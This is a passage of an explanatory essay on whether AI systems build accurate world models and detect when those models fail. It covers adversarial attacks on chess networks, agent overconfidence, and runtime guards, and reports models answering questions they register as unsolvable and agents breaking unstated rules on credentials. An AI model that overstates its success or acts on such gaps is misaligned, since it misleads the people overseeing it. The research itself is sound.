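| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first network was excellent by the usual measures. It almost never suggested an illegal turn, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But when the researchers replaced just 1% of its turns with forced detours, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

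The third network is harder to judge. When the team drew the map implied by its routes, the map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors can't explain this, because the team also added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, and those routes gave a far more accurate drawing. Yet the network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the team replaced half of its turns. An incoherent model can evidently be good enough for a task, even when the task is disrupted, and a low compression score alone doesn't predict failure.

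The third network trained on the most varied routes. It also had the most data, but the second network, which was the same size and saw about ten times as many routes as the first, did no better on detours. Efficient drivers rarely visit out-of-the-way streets or approach a street from an unusual direction, so their routes contain little information about what to do there. The same pattern appeared in Othello, where a network trained on championship games failed both tests and one trained on random games did well.

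The researchers built these small networks for the experiment. The same paper also tests some general language models on a seating puzzle with three people and three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed all the seats, but it scored only 0.21 on compression. The score was low because, when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, GPT-4 often accepted different further clues after each set. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and much stronger systems have replaced it, so its score is mostly of historical interest.

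### Orbits and forces

A good model should also help with questions that the network never practised. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The ellipses follow from this law, and so do answers to many questions that have nothing to do with orbits.

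Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the forces behind them. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planets circling a sun, and it predicted positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it a little further on a sample of true forces and had it predict the rest. A network that already represented masses and distances should have needed few examples, but this one did badly. Software that searched for the formula behind its answers found a different law for each sample of solar systems. In one of these laws, force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The task was possible, since a simple statistical method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

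The paper's Othello results suggest that such networks instead learn only as much about the board as their original training task requires. When the networks were trained to draw the board, their drawings often had discs in the wrong places but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. The earlier team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so at the start of training the symbols for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. The network never fully learned which bins were close together, and without accurate distances it could not have found a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues entered positions as ordinary numbers and added random noise during training so that small errors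 would not build up. With these changes, their network learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it began to represent forces instead of fitting curves.

This undermines any general claim that prediction can't lead a network to physical laws. But the researchers chose the short window because they knew that Newton's law needs only the last two positions. Someone looking for an unknown law would have to guess which restriction helps. The long-window network also had a good model, but it predicted orbits using geometry rather than Newton's forces.

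The 2025 paper also includes a small trial with three commercial systems of that year, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the path of a planet with ten force values and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor. However, the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and the trial covered only five solar systems. All three AI systems can state Newton's law, but they didn't recognise that it applied here.

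### Attacks on chess networks

A chess network's average accuracy can hide rare positions where it fails, and an opponent can search for those positions. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks of about 86 million parameters each, very small by current standards. They then played the networks against programs that made only legal moves, chosen to provoke an illegal reply. The networks trained on the largest sets of games made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. The strongest attack still drew an illegal move from most of the 24 networks in nearly every game.

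One of the toughest networks was trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The strongest attack beat it in about 39% of games that began with familiar openings, and in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves, 30 for each player. The network had seemed sound because good players reach only a small share of the possible positions, and it had learned to handle those. Many of the networks also became unreliable after move 150, when games ran longer than any in their training data, even though the rules stay the same.

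The attacks prove that a network can make legal moves 99.9% of the time and still have gaps in its model of the board that an opponent can find at will. They don't prove that the networks had no internal model of the board, because people playing blindfold, who also have only the list of moves to go on, lose track of pieces too.

The same study casts some doubt on probes. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes that read the board well. But when an attack targeting the probe's reading led a network trained on a large dataset to make an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. The network contained the information needed to rule out the move but did not appear to use it. This conflicts with the Othello experiments, where changing the internal board changed the moves. Both results may be right, because Balogh and Jelasity read only the last layer of each network and could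 have missed a board that earlier layers use.

### Explaining a concept and using it

People usually take a correct explanation as evidence that the speaker understands. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this inference works for people only because they misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly. If a language model can go wrong in ways that no person would, it may answer test questions correctly and still lack the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme but fills in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, then correctly judges that it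 doesn't rhyme.

The team tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. The reported failure rate for classifying examples is 55%, but random guessing would score 100% on that scale, so about 27% of the yes-or-no answers were wrong.

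A second measure needs no outside standard. A model produces either an example of a concept or a deliberate non-example, then judges in a separate conversation which of the two it is. The incoherence score is 0 if the model's judgements always match what it set out to produce and 1 if they match no better than chance. Scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64. Incoherence can't be a fixed property of language models, since it varied this much among models of the same generation. All seven models in the main test, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now out of date, and their failure rates shouldn't be used as estimates for current systems. The argument about exams doesn't depend on those rates, and it applies to any new system that people judge by tests designed for people. It does overstate people's understanding a little, since many students can recite a definition they can't use.

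### Keeping track of a changing world

Many uses of AI require a system to follow a situation as it changes. Predicting a single step in simple settings is close to solved. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that predict the results of actions, cites an accuracy of about 99% per step in text-based household and science games for models trained on tens of thousands of recorded games. But if each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent and never corrected, a prediction 100 steps ahead will be right about 37% of the time.

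*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of drift. In one set of tasks, a language model receives a story in instalments and has to keep records of the story's world up to date. If a courier carries an access card to a gate and a guard then opens the gate with it, the model has to record that the courier handed over the card, even if the story doesn't mention it. The eight models got between 69% and 81% of the events and other required items right, but only 51% to 74% of the relations between events, such as what had to happen before what. They did worst on causal relations. On average, they satisfied 68% of the causal requirements when they were given all the objects and rules, and 36% when they were given only a map.

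In another set of tasks, the models had to predict what the world would do next. Scores run from 0 to 1, and both missed changes and invented ones lower them. When the models could read the rules but got no feedback, they scored between 0.24 and 0.72. With only a rough description of the processes, no model scored above 0.15. These low scores are partly due to the test, which requires exact values that nobody could work out from a rough description. The models could often tell which rule would take effect without knowing the resulting numbers.

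Feedback helped a great deal. With a rough description and no feedback, average scores fell from 0.27 to 0.04 over a run. When the models saw the true state after each action, their scores stayed close to 0.4. Yet no model scored above 0.25 at predicting the world 48 time units ahead. The models tested include GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and Qwen-3.8-Max but none of the strongest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The main results also include no human scores for comparison, and people might do badly too at predicting dozens of exact values 48 time units ahead.

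*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger systems on a different task. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and three other language models wrote world models as formal games, with lists of players, states, actions and probabilities that a planning program could use. For nine simple games with known rules, 134 of the 135 results ran without error, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' own version. This is Smith's gap again, since a program can have no internal errors and still describe the wrong situation.

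It is unclear how many of the other 106 were really wrong. The most common fault was extra structure, and a model that splits one state into two loses marks even if the split is sensible. Claude Opus 5 produced an exact match in one of 27 attempts, while the much older and weaker Llama 3.3 produced nine. This suggests that the score partly measures how closely a system's level of detail matches the researchers'. The researchers had also switched off the AI systems' step-by-step reasoning.

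### Physical prediction in video

Video generators seem to offer a more direct test of physical knowledge, because a realistic clip of a bouncing ball has to get the bounce right. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing debate over whether these systems simulate the world or only produce plausible pictures of it.

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simulated shapes that moved and collided according to simple laws. The generators accurately predicted motions like those in training but failed outside that range. They seemed to copy the nearest training example, matching by colour first, then size, speed and shape, even though colour doesn't affect how the shapes move.

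In *IntPhys 2*, Florian Bordes and colleagues (2025) tested machines and people on pairs of computer-generated clips. One clip in each pair was possible, and the other broke a basic rule, for example because an object vanished while hidden from view. Most of the systems did about as well as guessing, while people were right almost every time. People did well here even though McCloskey's students drew falling balls in the wrong place, because noticing that something impossible has happened is easier than predicting a path on paper. Even babies can notice some impossible events.

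Both studies are old for this field, and current video systems may do better. The study of simulated shapes is more informative about causes, because the researchers controlled everything the generators had seen. Its findings are consistent with the taxi and chess results, in which networks were reliable near their training examples and much less reliable elsewhere.

### Discovering unknown rules

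The most striking recent change is on a test made up of small interactive games that come without instructions. ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built the games and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then win. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of earlier work on the foundation's tests, calls this skill "world model induction", which means building a model of the environment by exploring it.

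People can solve all the games. The score measures how efficiently a system plays them. For each level a system completes, the foundation compares the number of actions the system used with the number a fairly good human player needed, then averages the results across levels and games. A system that completes a level only after many wasted actions therefore scores low on it.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI systems scored close to zero. The leader, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised figure. The survey, published the same month, cited the failure of leading language models on interactive tests as a sign of "fundamental gaps" in their ability to explore. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

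The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the AI system and the system's actions back to the game. This is the figure to compare with other companies' systems. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the record of the session that the system can consult as it works. The higher score suggests that Astra could discover the rules well enough, and that many of its errors with the standard harness came from losing track of what it had already found out. That score may be more relevant to someone who wants to know what a working product can do, since products come with such features.

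A high score is good evidence that a system can build a usable model of a small, unfamiliar world by acting in it. Nobody could have claimed that in March. But the games are far simpler than a hospital ward or a road junction. They also let a player experiment, and a wrong guess loses only a few moves. A driverless car can't learn what a police officer's gesture means by testing several responses.

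### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that language models have the wrong kind of world model. In his view, text records too little about the physical world to teach a machine how it works. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed machines that would learn mainly by observing the world, as infants do. They would predict the important features of what happens next, ignoring unpredictable detail such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, and would choose actions by predicting their results. He was still critical of language models in September 2026, when the French magazine Alliancy quoted him in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* as calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

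Those who disagree can point to the scores. If language models could only repeat patterns from their training text, they should have kept failing a test made of new games, but they struggled with it for only about six months. A defender of LeCun could answer that Astra is no longer a pure language model, because companies now add a great deal of trial-and-error training to the original text prediction. That seems right, but a defender who says this concedes that systems built on language models can acquire what LeCun said they lacked.

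Some of the dispute is about definitions. Chu and colleagues distinguish systems that predict a single step, systems that can simulate a long series of actions without breaking the laws of their domain, and systems that revise their own model when its predictions fail. The taxi networks did the first very well but the second only on familiar routes. ARC-AGI-3 requires something like the third within a single game, but a system that can revise its guesses in a puzzle may still fail to detect that its model no longer fits a real situation.

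The broad version of LeCun's claim looks weaker than it did at the start of 2026, and most of the experiments that support it used networks thousands of times smaller than current systems. His narrower claim, that such systems understand the physical world poorly, is still open, because success at abstract games is little evidence that a machine can predict how a stack of plates will fall. The video results from 2024 and 2025 give this narrower claim limited support. But the systems that failed those tests had learned from images and video, so learning from something richer than text was not enough to fix the problem.

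## Can a machine tell when its model does not fit the situation?

A machine with an incomplete model can still be safe if it detects when the model no longer fits, because it can then stop or ask a person. Whether it can detect this depends on what information it lacks. A weather program that gives rain a 60% chance can report its uncertainty because its model includes both rain and no rain. The missile-warning system at Thule could not report uncertainty about whether a signal was an echo from the moon, because its model did not include that explanation.

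A machine can be very confident even when the true answer is missing from its model. Suppose someone shows a photograph of a fox to a program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. A typical network gives each label a score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The usual conversion raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the fox scores 4 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", the program reports:

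P(dog) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 54.6 / 57.3 ≈ 0.95

The 95% means only that the picture looks much more like a dog than a cat. A "neither" label would help if the training pictures included foxes, but engineers can only include the animals they think of.

*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes how researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign and a vision program read it as a 45 mph speed limit. A speed limit is an ordinary answer for such a program, so nothing about it looked wrong. Engineers usually respond to such failures by training the program on more examples of whatever went wrong. Cummings doubts that this can keep up, because every new sensor and set of conditions needs its own data.

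### Confidence and calibration

The simplest safeguard is a confidence threshold. The machine acts alone when its confidence is above, say, 90%, and otherwise hands the decision to a person, which engineers call deferral. The best threshold depends on how harmful mistakes and interruptions are, but no threshold will work if the machine's confidence has little to do with how often it is right.

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Engineers can check this on past answers and adjust the confidence figures. If only half of the "80%" answers were correct, they can relabel such answers as 50%.

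Calibration isn't enough, though. If 35% of tasks succeed, a program that gives every task a 35% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which tasks will fail. A useful system must also give higher confidence to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties in software agents. Three AI systems attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and a second copy of each system then reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 50%.

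| System | Average estimate | Actual success | Success ranked above failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

A standard statistical correction reduced the calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction lowers the estimates without changing their order, so they were still nearly useless for picking out the failures.

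Seeing more of the work didn't reliably help either. All three systems separated successes from failures slightly better before any code existed than after reviewing it, though with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its runs, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. When the researchers told the reviewers to look for bugs, Claude's ranking score rose from 55% to 64%, while GPT-5.2-Codex only lowered its confidence across the board.

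Other studies also find overconfidence. Halfway through long tasks, the agents in *Last Step Matters* (2026) were 77% confident on average, but they succeeded only 31% of the time. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked language models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting, and the average overestimate ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The models lowered their predictions on the harder of two sets of tasks, but not by enough. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), however, found that agents' confidence helps to rank cases, though it should not be read as a probability. The ranking seems useful in some settings and close to worthless in others, so engineers have to test it for each use.

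### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to set the threshold, and it guarantees a success rate under one assumption. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it in *Robots That Ask For Help* to decide when a robot should ask a question. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on it. A language model writes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the language model gives each option a probability.

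Suppose the engineers want the robot to keep the right option on its list in at least 90% of new cases. They collect 99 calibration cases in which a person has marked the right option. They score each case as 1 minus the probability the language model gave the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. They then take the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. If that score is 0.8, the robot will keep every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

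In a new case, the options might have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The robot keeps the two that reach 0.2 and asks the person to choose. If one option has a probability of 0.92, no other can reach 0.2, so the robot acts without asking.

The guarantee holds if the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, the right option has a probability of at least 0.2, so the robot keeps it.

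This works even when the language model is poorly calibrated. A worse model produces higher scores, which lower the threshold and make the system ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the options labelled D and E, the method still met its target, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

The team's robots used PaLM 2, a Google language model released in 2023. In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help, but it asked in 92% of them. A mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, so the robot can still fail while carrying it out, for example by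 dropping the bowl. The guarantee also requires the person to answer correctly.

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and that assumption fails when a situation lies outside the model. Suppose none of the 99 kitchens had a china bowl with a gold rim, which can spark in a microwave. In a new kitchen, the robot's object detector reports only a "china bowl", and the language model gives microwaving it a probability of 0.92, so the robot keeps only that option and acts on it. The right option was to leave the bowl out, but its probability was 0.02, which gave it a score of 0.98, above the cut-off of 0.8. If half of all new cases were like this, the robot would keep the right option about 45% of the time instead of 90%. Ren and colleagues give a related warning that their guarantee holds only if the text passed to the language model fully describes the objects in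 the scene.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The robot would be safer if it could recognise that a kitchen was unlike the ones used for calibration. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. A common type of detector compares the network's internal numbers for a new input with those for the training examples, and raises an alarm if they are too far apart. The engineers might set the cutoff so that 5% of familiar inputs cause false alarms.

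Such detectors raise false alarms and also miss situations that the model does not fit. A car in an unusual colour may set off the alarm, although its colour does not affect how to drive. A detector in the learning thermostat would miss a public holiday, because the thermostat's sensors measure nothing that distinguishes it from any other weekday.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied whether a system could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general. Such a system can train only on familiar examples, because nobody can supply examples of everything else. The researchers call detection learnable if some method, given enough familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible performance, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

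If there are no restrictions on the inputs, a machine trained only on familiar ones provably cannot always learn to detect unfamiliar ones, because the same input can come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar source. For example, a camera trained only on pictures of dogs could be placed on a farm where wolves look exactly like dogs at dusk. If 1 in 100 of the animals it sees at dusk is a wolf, the camera should treat them all as dogs. If 99 in 100 are wolves, it should flag them all. The training pictures are the same in both cases, so whatever the camera learns will be far from the best policy in at least one of them.

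Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they never overlap with familiar ones. A region of possible inputs with no training examples might be a rare part of the familiar world or might be unfamiliar, and the machine may not be able to tell which from the data. Fang and colleagues proved that, when there is no overlap, a standard type of neural network can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. That condition is of little practical help, because a system could meet the definition of learnability by memorising every familiar input and flagging the rest, and nobody can collect every possible photograph of a road.

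Their results are more encouraging for narrower problems. For example, detection is learnable when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both subject and style. This suggests that a system trained on road scenes could learn to flag an X-ray, but gives less reason to expect that it would flag a strange road scene. The researchers conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm". A longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar limits for detectors that only have to rank inputs by how familiar they are.

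Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think this theory is too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. Fang and colleagues require one rate of improvement that holds in every situation under consideration. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider a weaker standard, in which the amount of data needed can vary between situations, and several of the impossibility results then become positive. This is a fair reply to the claim that the theorems prove detection is hopeless, but it is less useful to an engineer deciding whether a particular detector has seen enough data, because the amount needed may depend on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has seen yet.

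### Disagreement among several models

Engineers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, or ask different AI systems the same question, and treat disagreement as a warning. The networks' outputs tend to match where the training examples determined the answer and to differ elsewhere.

This fails when all the models have the same gap. Three cat-and-dog programs will probably all call the fox a dog. Ren and colleagues ran their language model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counted how often it chose each option. In some cases, it never chose the right one.

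Kaddour and colleagues found an even clearer case of false agreement. When their three systems estimated the chance of success before starting, they agreed on whether they would succeed in 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared judgments were right. When the researchers had the systems look for bugs in the finished work, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared judgments were right. Agreement among systems that share training data and habits is weak evidence that they are right, though disagreement is still a reason to be careful.

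### Guards and surprises

A runtime guard is a separate, simpler program that checks each action a machine proposes and can block it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, favour guards because engineers can write them by hand and verify them by traditional methods, but can't fully analyse a large learned network or test it in more than a fraction of the situations it will meet. *Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems* likewise argues that engineers can usually guard a machine's actions if they take its model of the world as given. Making sure that the model is accurate is harder.

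A guard that relies on the machine's own model will share that model's errors. For instance, the guard in a driverless car could check a lane change by simulating it. If the car's perception system has missed a cyclist, the cyclist will be missing from the simulation too, so the guard will find no collision and approve the lane change.

The alternative is to give the guard its own sensors and a much simpler model. Automatic emergency braking works this way, using a radar and a few equations about how vehicles move. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can give strong assurance for such a system within narrow limits, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But a simple model makes the guard crude. If a car is about to drive safely over a cardboard box, the emergency system may detect only an obstruction and brake hard, which could cause a rear-end crash. The system also does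 nothing about hazards outside its limits.

Bloomfield and Rushby would add a middle layer, a second learned system that detects an unidentified object earlier and changes lanes as a precaution. They admit it is hard to show how much this variety helps in any particular design. Guards also need a list of hazards to check for, which is hard to write for a general-purpose language model because its developers don't know where people will use it.

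A machine can also check its model continuously by predicting what its sensors will show next. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this design for autonomous systems, and cite a theory that human perception works the same way. The machine adjusts its model after small errors, while a large error, which they call a surprise, triggers slower reasoning or a different model. This check reveals an omission only if the omission affects what the sensors measure. A thermostat built this way would detect an open window, because the room would warm more slowly than predicted, though it wouldn't identify the cause. It would not detect that the family was away, because an empty house warms as expected.

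### Whether language models ask

Language models can say that they don't know, or ask a question, but they often do neither. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues gave 20 language models questions that had no known answer, rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. Larger models were little better than smaller ones at declining to answer. Training for step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at this on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training is concentrated. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often register internally that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway. In these cases, the network contains the information but the model doesn't act on it. Both studies predate current systems.

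*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three software agents a tool for asking the user questions and ran each on 100 tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2's questions came on average 43% of the way through the work, and Claude's came 50% of the way through.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether an agent asks a question depends on what is missing from its instructions. The researchers prepared 48 tasks with full instructions, then removed or made vague the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent was allowed to do. They ran five language models with four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. A run counts as successful only if the agent finished the task and kept to all the constraints, including any removed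 from the instructions. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate that replaces the result of each run in which the agent asked with the same system's average result under full instructions.

| Instructions | Finished | Kept to constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
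| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the instructions leave out the goal, an agent can see that it has several possible tasks and no way to choose between them, because its model contains those possibilities. When the instructions leave out a constraint, the agent sees a clear task and finishes it without knowing that there is anything to be unsure about, because nothing suggests that a rule is missing. This probably explains why answers would help so much more with missing goals than with missing constraints.

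The zero for missing constraints looks worse than it is, because agents failed for breaking rules that nobody had told them. But some of the rules covered protected information such as credentials, and a careful new employee might have asked before opening it. How often an agent asks is also partly a design choice, since it varied with the harness. Averaged over all the incomplete instructions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

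Simply telling a language model to ask questions doesn't solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that the models then either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, describes similar behaviour in coding agents. Some were confident in wrong beliefs and never noticed that information was missing, while others detected their uncertainty but made the mistake anyway.

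Training works better. An agent in *CLEAT* (2026) learned to ask for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it correctly judged whether a question was necessary 84% of the time. A trained model in *Asking What Matters* (2026) matched GPT-5's results on programming tasks while asking fewer questions, an average of 3.0 instead of 5.1.

In these experiments, the researchers knew what information was missing and could reward the right question or decision. HiL-Bench reports that training in one field also made agents better at asking questions in others, which suggests that agents can learn something general about recognising gaps. But people had already identified the gaps in its tasks, and an agent that finds those may still miss one that nobody foresaw.

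## How should work be divided between people and machines?

No machine reliably notices every gap in its own model, so designers have to decide which parts of a task to give to machines and which to leave to people. Research on this problem, called function allocation, goes back to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control in the United States. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the report's list of 11 abilities, sorted by whether people or the machines of the time were better at them.

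| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant facts when needed | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
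| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who takes the list literally will give each function to people or machines, whichever does it better. Fitts and his nine co-authors were more cautious, warning that nobody could foresee what engineers would build.

Machines have since taken over much of the left-hand column. Electronic sensors detect light and sound far too faint for people, and a laptop can store more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. By 2011, according to de Winter and Dodou, computers also beat people at face recognition and lip-reading in some conditions. Fitts's team had written that nobody had built a machine that reasons inductively, from examples to a general rule. Every network trained on Othello games or taxi routes does this, though the rule it learns may not be the one its designers wanted.

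The other entries are harder to score. Chatbots now recall relevant facts well in conversation, which Dreyfus doubted machines could do, and an AI system that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game is improvising in some sense. "Judgement" is too vague to settle.

A few entries in the right-hand column have become less true. Language models are less consistent than an old adding machine and often give different answers to the same question. Information is also harder to erase from a trained network than from an adding machine, because engineers have no dependable way to make the network forget one fact.

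De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 people online to judge again whether people or machines are better at each ability on the list. Both groups favoured machines for detection, perception and long-term memory, where Fitts had favoured people. The survey measured opinion, not performance, and came well before chatbots.

### Levels and stages

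The list treats each function as belonging entirely to one side, but people and computers often share a decision. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, described ten ways of sharing one. The wording varies between publications, but the usual version runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything.
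2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
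10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

The scale combines who chooses, what the computer reports, and whether the person can stop it, but these don't always change together. MCAS moved the stabilizer without any message to the crew, which puts it near the end of the scale. But the pilots could interrupt it at any moment, which does not fit level 10.

A single level of automation also can't describe a whole job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level.

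Suppose a hospital wants software to sort head scans so that radiologists read the ones showing brain bleeds first. In the first stage, the software automatically collects each new scan and finds the patient's earlier ones. In the second, it estimates the probability of a bleed. In the third, it moves likely bleeds to the front of the queue and marks them, which is about level 7. Doctors still carry out the fourth stage, treating the patient.

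The harm from an error at one stage depends on how automated the later stages are. If software that prioritizes scans misses a bleed, the scan goes to the back of the queue and a radiologist reads it an hour late. If the hospital also lets the software clear scans it rates as unlikely to show a bleed, without a radiologist reading them, the same error sends the patient home. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone can't show whether the second arrangement is safe.

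Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels of automation mainly by their effects on people. The main questions were whether the automation reduces mental workload and whether people still understand the situation, keep checking the machine, and keep their skills. The machine's reliability and the severity of a bad outcome were secondary criteria.

### The substitution myth

Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. This is Woods's main argument against Fitts's list. He uses the term "Substitution Myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a person's part of the work without changing the rest.

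The scan software would give radiologists two tasks they didn't have when they read scans in the order they arrived. They would have to learn which bleeds the software tends to miss, and they would have to watch for an urgent patient whose scan looks normal and who is now at the back of the queue.

The hospital may also respond to the time saved by sending more scans. Woods calls this the law of stretched systems, which says that organisations use any improvement to make people work faster or take on harder jobs. He cites Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner's review of Gulf War equipment. Designers had meant much of the equipment to reduce the strain on its operators, but commanders used almost every advance to demand more of them.

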